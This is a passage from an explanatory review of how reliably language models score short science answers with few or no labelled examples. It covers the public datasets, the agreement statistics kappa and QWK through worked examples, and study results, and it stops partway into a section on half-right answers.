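# Automated scoring of short science answers with few or no labelled examples: how reliable it is and when low-stakes use is defensible

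## Short science answers, human scores and measures of agreement

Automated short answer scoring uses software to score brief written replies to questions. A short science answer runs from a phrase to a few sentences and is scored on its scientific content, not on style, grammar or spelling. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, distinguish short answers from essays in the same way and trace research on the problem back to 1988. For most of the time since then, a working scorer had to be prepared separately for every question. Somebody either wrote patterns for the acceptable answers by hand or collected many answers that people had already scored for a program to learn from, and few teachers can do either for a question they have just written.

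Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no such preparation. They can score an answer using only the question and some scoring rules. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, point out that this lets teachers, and not only the organisations that run tests, use automated scoring. But the human-scored answers that trained the older systems also served to test them, so a teacher who starts without any has nothing to check the model's scores against.

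### One question and its rubric

A rubric is the set of written rules for what an answer must contain to earn each score. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) includes a German physics question with its rubric. Students were given measurements from a solar cell and had to write two "the more … the more" statements about how to align it.

| Score | What the rubric requires | An answer at this level |
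|---|---|---|
| 0 | No "the more … the more" statement about the angle of the light or the lit area | The cell has to face the lamp. (invented for illustration) |
| 1 | One such statement, about either the angle or the area | The more the angle differs, the more the readings differ too. (a student's answer, translated) |
| 2 | Two statements, one about the angle and one about the area | The voltage is higher the more directly the light hits the panel, and lower the more of the panel is in shade. (a student's answer, paraphrased) |

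The middle answer earns the point because the rubric asks only for a statement about the angle. A strict physics teacher might give it nothing, since the student never says which way the readings move. The invented answer above it arguably contains more usable physics but doesn't earn the point. A scorer, human or machine, has to apply this particular rubric rather than judge how much the student knows in general.

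Errors go in two directions. A false pass is a wrong answer marked right, and a false fail is a right answer marked wrong.

### What the machine receives before it scores

A labelled answer is a student answer that a person has already scored with the rubric. Scoring methods differ mainly in how many labelled answers they need for the question being scored. Zero-shot scoring uses none, so the model works only from the question, a rubric or a model answer. Few-shot scoring adds a handful of labelled answers to the prompt, which is the text given to the model, without changing the model itself. A fine-tuned scorer is a model that has been trained further on labelled answers, usually hundreds of them, to adjust its internal parameters.

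Researchers use "zero-shot" loosely. Sun and colleagues ran three versions. In the first, the model received only the student's answer and the names of the score levels. In the second it received the full rubric text, and in the third the question and a sample solution as well. All three count as zero-shot because the prompt contains no scored student answers, but the third depends on a teacher having written a good rubric and a good sample solution. A study may also call its method zero-shot when an expert has written sample answers for each score, because no student wrote them.

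Tian and colleagues built their grader on commercial models without training them, but their prompt contained the official rubric from the Massachusetts state tests and sample student answers at different score points. Those samples are labelled answers, so this is few-shot scoring by the definitions above. Shermis (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses*, even describes another team's "zero-shot" condition as "one example". It is worth checking what the prompt contained before drawing conclusions from a published figure.

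Developers can also fine-tune a model on labelled answers to many questions and then use it to score answers to a new one. This arrangement fits none of these categories neatly, because the model has had plenty of training in scoring but has been given no labelled answers to the new question. Researchers test it by holding back whole questions from the training data, usually called "unseen questions" in their papers.

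### Formative use and grading

Formative use means that a score guides further teaching or learning. For example, a teacher might look over the class's answers and decide what to explain again the next day. In grading, which researchers call summative use, the score is recorded or used to certify something. Teachers seem to make this distinction too. Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 19 school teachers in which more than 56% used AI for formative assessment, but the teachers distrusted automated scores for summative purposes.

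Low-stakes use overlaps with formative use but is not the same. A use is low-stakes when a wrong score has small and reversible consequences for the student. Most formative uses qualify, but a formative score that puts a child in the slower group for a whole term does not. A quiz grade worth one per cent of the year's mark very nearly qualifies.

### Three public datasets

Much of the evidence on short answer scoring comes from a few public collections of student answers, and their quirks affect the results.

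ASAP-SAS is the short-answer part of the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a competition that the Hewlett Foundation funded in 2012. It has ten questions from US state tests and, by Higgins and colleagues' count, about 27,400 answers. Average answer length ranges from 23 to 59 words across the questions. Higgins and colleagues list five questions as science or biology and five as English language arts, while Shermis puts question 10 with the English ones, so an average over all ten mixes science with reading comprehension. Two people scored each answer on a scale of 0–2 or 0–3. Under the competition's rules, which *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) also follows, the machine is judged by how well its scores match the first person's. Stray spaces break up words in the answers to question 10, and a few answers seem to stop after their first words.

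SciEntsBank has far fewer answers per question. Hugging Face's *SciEntsBank* page lists nearly 11,000 answers to 197 questions from 15 areas of science, or about 55 per question. The dataset supplies a reference answer for each question instead of a rubric, and the labels describe how the student's answer relates to it. *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) gives the five labels as correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and "non-domain" (no subject content at all). Coarser versions use three labels or two. According to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), two people labelled the answers independently and a third chose between their labels. The five labels do not form a scale, since a contradictory answer is neither better nor worse than an irrelevant one, so that paper had to map them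 onto grades from 0 to 3 to treat them as scores. SciEntsBank has separate test sets for new answers to familiar questions, for new questions and for new areas of science. The second and third sets match the situation of a teacher with a new question.

ALICE is the newest of the three and the closest to ordinary school marking. It holds 16,572 German answers to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each question has its own three-level rubric and a sample solution. Answers to the science questions also have separate scores for the use of particular concepts, such as thermal energy, and for skills such as reasoning. Sun and colleagues hold back 22 questions, with 3,096 answers, as unseen questions. *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the research competition that the data grew out of.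 Results from the competition are not directly comparable with results from the larger ALICE set, because the answers and the division into training and test data differ.

### Three statistics from one table

Suppose that a teacher and a machine each score the same 100 answers to one question from 0 to 2. The numbers are invented.

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
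| **Human: 0** | 22 | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| **Human: 1** | 8 | 22 | 10 | 40 |
| **Human: 2** | 1 | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 31 | 36 | 33 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which both gave the same score. Those answers lie on the diagonal:

exact agreement = (22 + 22 + 22) / 100 = 0.66

Two scorers who assigned scores at random would also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa takes this into account. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each scorer uses each score:

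kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The teacher gives 30% of the answers a score of 0 and the machine gives 31% a 0, so by chance both would give a 0 to 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.093 of the answers. Adding the corresponding products for the other two scores gives p_e = 0.093 + 0.144 + 0.099 = 0.336. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.336) / (1 − 0.336), or about 0.49, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

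Kappa counts every disagreement alike. A 2 in place of a 0 costs no more than a 2 in place of a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, makes a disagreement count by the square of its size in score points. The ASAP-SAS competition ranked its entrants by this statistic, and *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) sets it out in the usual form:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

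O is the observed number of answers in a cell of the table, E is the number expected there by chance, i and j are the two scores, and N is the number of score levels. With three levels, the weight is 0 for agreement, 1/4 for a one-point disagreement and 1 for a two-point disagreement. The table has 32 one-point disagreements and 2 two-point disagreements, so the weighted total is 32 × 1/4 + 2 = 10. The numbers expected by chance are 47.2 and 19.2, which give a weighted total of 11.8 + 19.2 = 31. QWK is therefore 1 − 10/31, or about 0.68.

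So a machine that matches the teacher on two answers in three looks middling at 0.49 and nearly good at 0.68, just under the 0.70 that Tian and colleagues report as a common minimum for QWK. It is the same machine and the same 100 answers. The gap arises because nearly all its errors are one point wide, and QWK is lenient towards those. Whether a teacher should be lenient too depends on what follows from the score. If a 2 means "this student can move on", then the table contains 11 false passes and 8 false fails. Reducing it to that single decision gives an exact agreement of 81% and a kappa of 0.56, so merging score levels changes the figures yet again. (On a sample of only 100 answers they would all have wide margins of error as well.)

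When most answers deserve the same score, exact agreement can be high even if the program can't tell good answers from bad ones. If 80 of 100 answers deserve a 0, a program that gives every answer a 0 reaches 80% exact agreement, but its kappa is zero.

Real data behave in the same way. Shermis reports all three statistics for the two human scorers of ASAP-SAS. These are the training-set figures for the five questions that Higgins and colleagues class as science or biology, from state tests of 2010–2011:

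| Question | Scale | Answers | Exact agreement | Kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 1,672 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0–3 | 1,278 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0–3 | 1,795 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0–3 | 1,797 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0–2 | 1,640 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The two human scorers agreed more often on question 10 than on question 2, and their kappa was higher, but their QWK was lower. This is partly because question 10 has three score levels and question 2 has four, and QWK penalises a one-point disagreement more on a shorter scale. Exact agreement was eight percentage points higher on question 6 than on question 1, but kappa was only 0.03 higher. The average score on question 6 was 0.25 out of 3, so most students scored zero, and two scorers would have agreed on most answers by chance.

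Some studies report accuracy, which is another name for exact agreement. Others report F1, which is common in work on SciEntsBank and ALICE. For each score level, F1 combines the share of the machine's awards of that score that were right with the share of answers deserving that score that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the levels. None of these measures can be converted to kappa without the full table of scores, and Tian and colleagues repeat an earlier paper's advice to examine that table rather than rely on a summary number.

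### Why human agreement is the yardstick, and where it bends

A machine's QWK means little without the human–human QWK for the same question. On question 4 of ASAP-SAS, a reading question, Higgins and colleagues give a human–human QWK of 0.738 over 1,657 answers. On question 6 it is 0.961 over 1,797. A machine with a QWK of 0.74 would match human agreement on question 4 but fall far below it on question 6. When two trained people using the same rubric often differ, the rubric or the answers must leave room for judgement, and it seems unreasonable to hold software to a stricter standard than a second human scorer. This is the reason for the convention that machine–human agreement should at least equal human–human agreement.

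The convention treats the human score as the truth, but human scores contain errors because people tire, misread and get careless. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) models each human score as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of scorers would give. The reliability of the human scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. Under this model, even a machine that always returned the true score would correlate with the human scores only at the square root of their reliability. Its QWK would be about the same, provided that its scores had the same mean and spread as the human ones.

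A machine's agreement with the average of two people's scores can be higher than the agreement between those two people, even when the machine is no better than either of them. If two scorers agree at a QWK of 0.70, the reliability of one person's score is about 0.70, and a perfect machine would reach a QWK of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70) against that person. Averaging the two people's scores cancels some of their error and raises the reliability to about 0.82, so the perfect machine would reach 0.91 against the average. A machine as error-prone as one person would reach about 0.76 against the average, compared with 0.70 between the two people.

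This matters for any claim that a system "exceeds human agreement". On one essay question from an earlier round of the same prize, Uto found a QWK of 0.721 between two human scorers. A fine-tuned BERT-type model, an older design, reached 0.803 against the two scorers' combined score. A machine with one person's error rate would have reached 0.777 on that second comparison, so the model's lead over a human scorer was about 0.03 rather than 0.08.

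Uto tested the method on essays and says it applies to short answers in the same way. I would be more cautious about applying the exact numbers to short answers, because Uto lists very coarse scales and highly skewed scores among the conditions that still need checking, and ASAP-SAS questions 5 and 6 have both.

The method also assumes that the human scorers' errors are independent. If both scorers mark down a correct idea because it is worded unexpectedly, averaging their scores will not remove the error, and a machine that makes the same mistake will look accurate. High agreement between human scorers shows that they apply the rubric consistently, but not necessarily correctly.

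Reported agreement between human scorers can also be too high. Higgins and colleagues noticed that agreement on some ASAP-SAS questions was well above that in earlier studies, and they doubted whether the two scorers had always worked independently. Shermis describes a "read behind" procedure, in which states have a second person score a sample of the answers to check the first scorer. If some of those second readers could see the first score, then 0.96 overstates how well people agree, and the gap between machines and people is smaller than the published comparisons suggest. We can't tell how much smaller without more detail on how the states ran their scoring.

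Close agreement between human scorers does not mean that a question is easy for a machine to score. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from language models on the ten ASAP-SAS questions and found no statistical effect of human agreement on the models' performance. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

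## Scoring with no labelled answers

A program with no scored student answers to learn from needs another way to determine what each score means. Researchers have used two main methods. In the older one, experts write a sample answer for each score level, and a small language model finds the sample closest to the student's answer. In the newer one, a teacher or researcher gives a large language model the question, the rubric and usually a model answer, and asks for a score. The older method now looks dated, but every step can be inspected, and its developers were early to suggest that imperfect scores might be good enough for low-stakes use.

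### Matching an answer to expert samples

Wu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Exemplar as Next Sentence Prediction (MeNSP)*, used a BERT-type language model. Models of this type are trained on ordinary text with exercises such as filling in a missing word or judging whether two passages belong together (next-sentence prediction). They don't chat or follow instructions.

The team first tried the missing-word exercise. They put the student's answer and the rubric into a template with a blank where the score should go, and the model filled the blank almost at random. Next-sentence prediction brought a different problem. A rubric is written in teachers' language ("Student can specify Sam's claim and corresponding evidence") and a twelve-year-old's answer is not, so the model kept judging that the two didn't belong together. The team therefore replaced the rubric with sample answers, which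 they call exemplars. The finished procedure has three steps:

1. Experts write an answer that deserves full marks (level 2). They then delete elements from it and adjust the sentences to produce exemplars for level 1 and level 0.
2. The model converts the student's answer and the exemplars into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. If the student's vector is too far from the vector of the perfect answer, the program gives a zero and stops.
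3. For every other answer, the model estimates how likely it is that the answer and each exemplar belong together. The student gets the level of the exemplar that fits best.

Write R for the student's answer, E_g for the exemplar at level g, and z for the vector of a text. Step 2 gives a zero when

cos(z_R, z_2) < θ, with θ = [cos(z_0, z_2) + cos(z_1, z_2)] / 2

Here cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|), which approaches 1 as two vectors come to point in the same direction. Step 3 is

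score(R) = the level g with the largest f(R, E_g)

where f is the model's next-sentence probability. Suppose that the level-0 exemplar has a cosine of 0.70 with the perfect answer and the level-1 exemplar has 0.90 (invented numbers). The cut-off θ is then 0.80. A student's answer at 0.76 scores zero, and one at 0.84 goes on to step 3.

Zeros have a separate test because there are only a few ways to be right but too many ways to be wrong for anyone to write exemplars of them all. That is sensible, but the cut-off still depends on a single wrong answer, which the experts made by trimming a perfect one. The trimmed answer may well be closer to the perfect one than most real wrong answers are, which would raise the cut-off and fail more students. Neither step checks whether the science is correct. "The gas rises" and "the gas sinks" are nearly the same sentence, so a small model could easily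 treat them as a match.

The test data came from 931 students in grades 5 to 8, who wrote 2,081 answers to three questions about scientific arguments. In one question, a character called Sam argues that gas particles in a box collect at the top, as bubbles do in soda. Scores ran from 0 to 2. The team tried the zero-shot method and also tried adjusting the model on one or three scored examples per level. Some examples were real student answers picked at random. ChatGPT drafted the others from the exemplars, and people checked and corrected them. The figures are Cohen's kappa, averaged over five runs with different random choices.

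| Scored examples per level | Question G4 (770 answers) | Question G5 (669 answers) | Question G6 (642 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| One student answer | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Three student answers | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| One written for the purpose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Three written for the purpose | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Random scoring gave kappas around zero, so the method clearly does better than chance. But the paper cites a kappa of about 0.4 as the usual minimum for accepting a scoring model, and without examples only G5 reaches it. G5 also has the highest F1 (0.81, against 0.54 and 0.57 for the others), but this is probably inflated because most of the G5 answers had the same score. A conventional classifier that had seen one written example per level reached an F1 of 0.52 on G5, compared with 0.26 on G4, even though its kappa on G5 was practically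 zero.

The examples helped on G4 but hurt performance on the other two questions. The paper reports only that it did not improve there, but on G5 kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.25 with three written examples per level. The team suspects that the examples lacked variety. Their three level-1 examples for G4 all repeat that the air in a balloon spreads everywhere, whereas real students give many different partly correct answers. Results also varied with the choice of examples. With one random student answer per level, the kappas on G5 had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five repetitions, so a teacher who labelled three answers could get a decent scorer or a poor one, with no way to tell which.

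Wu and colleagues conclude that scoring of this accuracy may be used for low-stakes formative assessment. Their experiments measured only agreement with human scores, so this is an opinion about classroom use that they did not test.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can follow written instructions, so the rubric can go into the prompt unchanged. For the German ALICE questions, for example, Sun and colleagues instruct the model to compare the student's answer with every level of the rubric and to ignore style unless style is part of the rubric. If the prompt includes the question and a sample solution, the model is to treat them as aids to understanding, not as requirements. It must reply with one to three sentences of reasoning and the exact name of one level. A program sends the same prompt for each student, changing only the answer, and collects the level names.

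Lee, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring*, measured what each part of such a prompt contributes. They used 1,650 answers from American middle-school students to six tasks about particles, temperature and changes of state. In one task, water vapour from a shower meets a cold mirror. The rubric has two components: the vapour turns from gas to liquid, and this happens because the particles slow down. An answer with both is "Proficient", an answer with one is "Developing" and an answer with neither is "Beginning". Three of the six tasks used all three levels, and the other three used only "Proficient" and "Beginning".

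The team compared prompts with and without a request to reason step by step, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. These are GPT-4's average accuracies over the six tasks:

| The prompt contained | No scored examples | Four scored examples |
|---|---|---|
| The student's answer | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| The answer and step-by-step reasoning | 0.553 | 0.652 |
| The answer, step-by-step reasoning, the question and the rubric | 0.683 | 0.698 |

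In the zero-shot column, step-by-step reasoning alone added less than half a percentage point, while reasoning together with the question and rubric added 13.4 points. The paper gives this gain as "13.44%", and later papers repeat it, but it is a difference in percentage points. The team credits the combination, but their design can't really show that, because no prompt contained the rubric without the request to reason. The gain could come almost entirely from the rubric, or from the question, which the model had not seen in the first two rows. Teachers wouldn't score answers without knowing the question, so the more useful comparison is in the bottom row, where four scored examples added only 1.5 points once the model had the question and the rubric.

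Accuracy is hard to compare with other studies, but for the two-level tasks it converts exactly to kappa. The human scores in each of these tasks split evenly, with 120 answers at each level, so chance agreement is 0.5 however often the machine gives each score, and kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1. With the question, the rubric and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracies convert to kappas of 0.36, 0.52 and 0.69. With the answer alone, the kappas were between 0.28 and 0.33. For the three-level tasks the paper reports QWK, which was 0.35, 0.58 and 0.63 with the full zero-shot prompt. The human scorers had agreed at a kappa above 0.75 on every task.

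Whether GPT-4 was too lenient or too strict depended on the task. On the two-level task with the lowest kappa, it recognised every proficient answer but passed 64% of the weak ones. On the three-level tasks, it was too strict at the top level and recognised only 43%, 42% and 10% of the proficient answers, though the last figure is based on just 20 answers. (These figures assume that the paper's table swaps the names of the top and bottom levels for the three-level tasks, as the text and answer counts suggest.) A teacher therefore can't correct a model's scores by assuming that it is generally too lenient or generally too strict.

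The even split also makes these figures artificial. In the original data for one task, about 78% of answers were at the lowest level, and Lee and colleagues balanced the test set so that this skew could not inflate accuracy. That was reasonable, but accuracy in an ordinary class would differ.

### Whether the model uses the rubric's criteria

A model can give the right score for the wrong reason, and it will then fail on answers where that reason leads to the wrong score. To check for this, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, asked language models to write out the analytic rubric (a list of separate criteria) they used to score students' written answers to science tasks, and compared it with the human graders' rubric. The two differed notably, and the models often took shortcuts, skipping the chain of reasoning that a human grader would look for. The lead author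 and several others also worked on MeNSP or on the GPT-4 study, so all three studies come from one research group at the University of Georgia.

The shortcuts were worst when the prompt contained graded answers with no explanation of the grades, according to the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). It reports 33.5% accuracy without human-made rubrics and just over 50% with them. These figures are low even compared with GPT-4's in the earlier study, and the work first appeared in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. However, the ALICE results below support the finding that a good human rubric narrows the gap.

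A model's list of its own scoring criteria is generated text and may not describe how it produced the scores. Lee and colleagues give a small example. One rubric required a single idea, that particles move faster when water is heated. GPT-3.5 wrote that a student's answer contained this idea, but still placed the answer at the lowest level. GPT-4 followed the rubric's structure on the same task. The reasons a model gives with its scores are still useful because a teacher can easily spot a contradiction like this one, but a sensible-looking reason is weaker evidence that the score is right.

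### Newer models on unseen questions

The ALICE study includes the broadest recent zero-shot test, on 22 held-out questions. Five of the questions, with 497 of the answers, are in mathematics, and the rest are in biology, chemistry and physics. Sun and colleagues emphasise macro-F1 and report QWK in an appendix. The table gives both metrics for the overall score on the three-level scale.

| Model and release year | QWK, level names only | QWK, with rubric | QWK, with rubric, question and solution | Macro-F1, with rubric, question and solution |
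|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 0.32 | 0.67 | not reported | 0.66 |

The rubric made most of the difference here. Every prompt asked for a short reason, so this time a request for reasoning can't explain the gain. Replacing bare level names with the rubric text more than doubled GPT-5-mini's QWK but barely raised Llama-3.1-8B's. A rubric only helps a model that can apply it, and the smallest models, which a school could run on its own computer, mostly couldn't. Adding the question and sample solution helped GPT-4o-mini a little and made Mistral-7B's scoring worse.

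The abstract of the ALICE paper states that zero-shot models "generally trail supervised approaches", which are fine-tuned on labelled answers to other questions. The gap exists on average but is small for a teacher with a new question. On the overall score for unseen questions, the best fine-tuned model reached a QWK of 0.70, against 0.67 for GPT-5-mini with only the rubric and the answer. On the separate scores for scientific concepts, GPT-5-mini had the higher QWK, at 0.70 against 0.65, and the two tied on macro-F1 at 0.60. Human scorers had agreed on the concept scores at a QWK between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the subject.

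Scoring was much less accurate for skills such as reasoning or forming a hypothesis. GPT-5-mini had a QWK of 0.33, against 0.56 for the best fine-tuned model and between 0.65 and 0.78 for human scorers. The choice of statistic matters a great deal here, because GPT-4o-mini had the best zero-shot macro-F1 on skills, 0.60, close to its result on the overall score, but its QWK on skills was 0.25. These results suggest that zero-shot scorers are fairly good at detecting whether a student has used the idea of thermal energy, but rather bad at detecting whether the student has reasoned from the evidence.

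In an announcement from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, Detmar Meurers argues for a stronger conclusion, that reliable scoring of free-text answers needs specific approaches and that general AI applications are not enough (IWM, 2026). His team at the institute won the 2026 competition on the related German data, for both new answers and new questions, with a method built on fine-tuning. The win shows that fine-tuning was the best method entered. It is weaker evidence that prompting can't be reliable, because a small general model came close to the fine-tuned ones in the ALICE tables.

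### Run-to-run consistency

A language model may give the same answer different scores on different occasions, because it normally picks its words with some randomness. It is tempting to run the scorer several times and, if the scores hardly change, to trust them. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, collected the data to test this idea. They took 996 answers from SciEntsBank and had three models, GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen, score each one three times. The paper doesn't name the versions. The models compared each answer with the question and reference answer and gave 0 to 4 points on each of five aspects:

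- coverage of the required concepts
- correct relations between them
- completeness of the reasoning
- absence of contradictions
- relevance to the subject

The score for an answer was the average of the five.

Zhao and Li measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Roughly, this is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from differences between runs. For a single GPT run it was 0.935. Averaging three runs cancels some of the noise and raises it to

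3 × 0.935 / (1 + 2 × 0.935) = 0.977

DeepSeek reached 0.992 on the same measure and Qianwen 0.981. By the usual standards for test scores these figures are superb.

Two GPT runs gave exactly the same average score for only 36% of the answers, and the typical difference was 0.24 points. Since an average of five whole-number scores moves in steps of 0.2, that is about one point on one of the five aspects. The ICC is still high because these differences are tiny compared with the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

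Agreement with the official labels was a different matter. Zhao and Li counted an average of 3.0 or more as a pass and compared the result with SciEntsBank's two-way label. The table for GPT follows from the error counts and rates that they report:

| | GPT: pass | GPT: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official label: correct** | 173 | 77 | 250 |
| **Official label: incorrect** | 77 | 669 | 746 |
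| **Total** | 250 | 746 | 996 |

Accuracy was 0.845, but failing every student would have given 0.749, and kappa was only 0.589. GPT passed 250 answers, 77 of them wrongly, and failed 77 of the 250 correct answers. Nearly a third of its passes were therefore wrong, despite an ICC of 0.977. Running it more often would hardly help, because only about 2% of the variation in the averaged scores was noise. Lee and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 in 2023. A majority vote over three runs at a more random setting was slightly less accurate than a single run at the most predictable setting (0.680 against 0.698).

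Adding a second and third model did not catch most of GPT's mistakes either. All three models were wrong on the same 89 answers, more than half of GPT's 154 errors. Some of these answers may be mislabelled, since Zhao and Li had no fresh human scores to check the labels against. Others are presumably answers that any model of this kind would get wrong. Averaging all three models gave a kappa of 0.554, lower than GPT's own.

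GPT's scores were better at ranking answers than at deciding which ones pass. GPT scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time (AUC 0.909). Answers near the pass mark were harder to separate. Correct answers averaged 3.18 points and partially correct ones, which the two-way label counts as incorrect, averaged 2.53. Contradictory answers averaged only 1.48. Many of the false passes are therefore probably incomplete answers rather than nonsense, which a teacher might mind less.

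The models also differed in strictness. Qianwen was the strictest and failed half of the 250 correct answers. Lowering its pass mark from 3.0 to 2.5 raised its kappa from 0.494 to 0.523, but identifying the better pass mark requires labelled answers.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a November study of zero-shot essay scoring with open-weight models, found the same weakness: the models ranked essays roughly as humans did but got the scale wrong. Once a few dozen human-scored essays had been used to set the scale, essay length alone predicted the human scores better than any of the language models did. That result doesn't seem to carry over to short science answers. In Zhao and Li's data, length had an AUC of 0.585, barely better than chance.

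### The range of agreement so far

The table below lists the zero-shot results on science answers, with kappa and QWK shown separately. For studies that tried several prompts, the table includes only the results from prompts that contained the rubric.

| Statistic | Models | Questions and answers | Agreement with human scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | BERT-type model with expert exemplars, 2023 | 3 questions, 2,081 answers, three levels | 0.30–0.57 | Wu and colleagues |
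| Kappa | GPT-4, 2023 | 3 tasks, 720 answers, two levels | 0.36–0.69 (calculated from accuracy) | Lee and colleagues |
| Kappa | GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen, versions not named, 2026 study | number of questions not given, 996 answers, two levels | 0.49–0.59 | Zhao and Li |
| QWK | GPT-4, 2023 | 3 tasks, 930 answers, three levels | 0.35–0.63 | Lee and colleagues |
| QWK | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, 2024 | 22 questions, 3,096 answers, three levels | 0.33–0.56 | Sun and colleagues |
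| QWK | GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | the same 22 questions | 0.55–0.60 | Sun and colleagues |
| QWK | GPT-5-mini, 2025 | the same 22 questions | 0.67 | Sun and colleagues |

The ranges in the GPT-4 and BERT-type rows show the spread between single questions, while those in the ALICE rows pool 22 questions and show the spread between models or prompts. A model with a pooled figure of 0.67 can still do far worse on some questions. The essay study cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which agreement between language models and human scorers ranged from a QWK of 0.00 to 0.97.

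No row reaches the usual minimum QWK of 0.70, though GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, comes close. Tian and colleagues tested stronger GPT-5 and Claude models, but the table excludes those results because the scoring was few-shot. Published zero-shot tests on short science answers do not yet cover the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably do better, since QWK rose from 0.55 to 0.67 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same questions and rubrics. Further improvement depends partly on the rubrics, because a more capable model still has to guess where a particular teacher would draw the line between a partly correct answer and a correct one.

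## Adding labelled answers: what a few, dozens and hundreds change

Labelled answers can show a model how a teacher separates partly correct answers from correct ones, but they take time to produce. Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?*, estimate that teachers would need at least 11 hours to mark 1,710 short answers as right or wrong, or about 23 seconds per answer. At that pace, labelling 25 answers takes ten minutes, 100 takes about 40 minutes and 600 takes nearly four hours. Marking against a rubric with several criteria takes longer.

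A teacher with one class of 30 gets only 30 answers to a new question, so after labelling 25 of them the teacher has nearly finished the marking. Labelling more only makes sense for questions that several classes answer or that are reused every year.

### A handful of examples in the prompt

Henkel and colleagues tested GPT-4 on student answers to 12 questions, half science and half history, from Carousel, a British quiz platform for schools. They removed blank answers and exact matches to the model answer, so every remaining answer needed some judgement. GPT-4 received the question, the model answer and the student's answer, and marked the student's answer correct or incorrect. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.68 without examples and 0.70 with a few (the paper doesn't say how many). Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made a much larger difference, since GPT-3.5 reached only 0.45 with examples.

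Two teachers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4, and the paper describes GPT-4 as very close to human level. The gap is probably wider, because the teachers were compared with each other, while GPT-4 was compared with labels that a third teacher had settled whenever the first two disagreed. If teachers' errors are independent and equally common in both directions, another teacher would reach a kappa of about 0.84 against those labels, which would put GPT-4 about 0.14 behind a teacher rather than 0.05.

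GPT-4 scored longer answers poorly even when given a few labelled examples. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* (Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, 2024) tested several methods on a randomly chosen fifth of the answers to each ASAP-SAS question. GPT-4's average QWK was 0.26 with no examples and 0.30 with three examples per score (9 to 12 labelled answers). These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the zero-shot average covers only five of the ten questions. In preliminary trials, GPT-3.5's QWK fell from 0.15 with one example per score to 0.03 with ten.

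Models trained on the other four-fifths of the answers, more than a thousand per question, did much better. A BERT-type model reached 0.74 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 0.61. Chamieh and colleagues concluded that there was no basis yet for using large language models to score short answers. But their method may partly explain why their zero-shot figures were low, even for GPT-4. They prompted the models for a score without reasoning, and their program assigned a random score if a reply contained no number. On a set of US citizenship questions with answers of about four words, GPT-4 reached 0.86 without examples and 0.87 with them.

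Other studies found similarly small effects. Lee and colleagues found that examples added little to GPT-4's accuracy, and examples helped on only one of the three MeNSP questions. A conference abstract, *GenAI-Enhanced Automated Scoring of Scientific Explanation Open-Ended Responses Using Learning Progression Rubrics* (2026), reports a few-shot QWK above 0.65, but it covers only one question and doesn't name the model.

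### Half-right answers

An average can hide which students benefit from the examples. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, a study by the Weizmann Institute of Science and the testing organisation ETS. Israeli high-school students answered two biology questions in Hebrew, one on how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise and one on why a man with anaemia finds exercise difficult. Both questions used the same rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer mentions a change in energy production.

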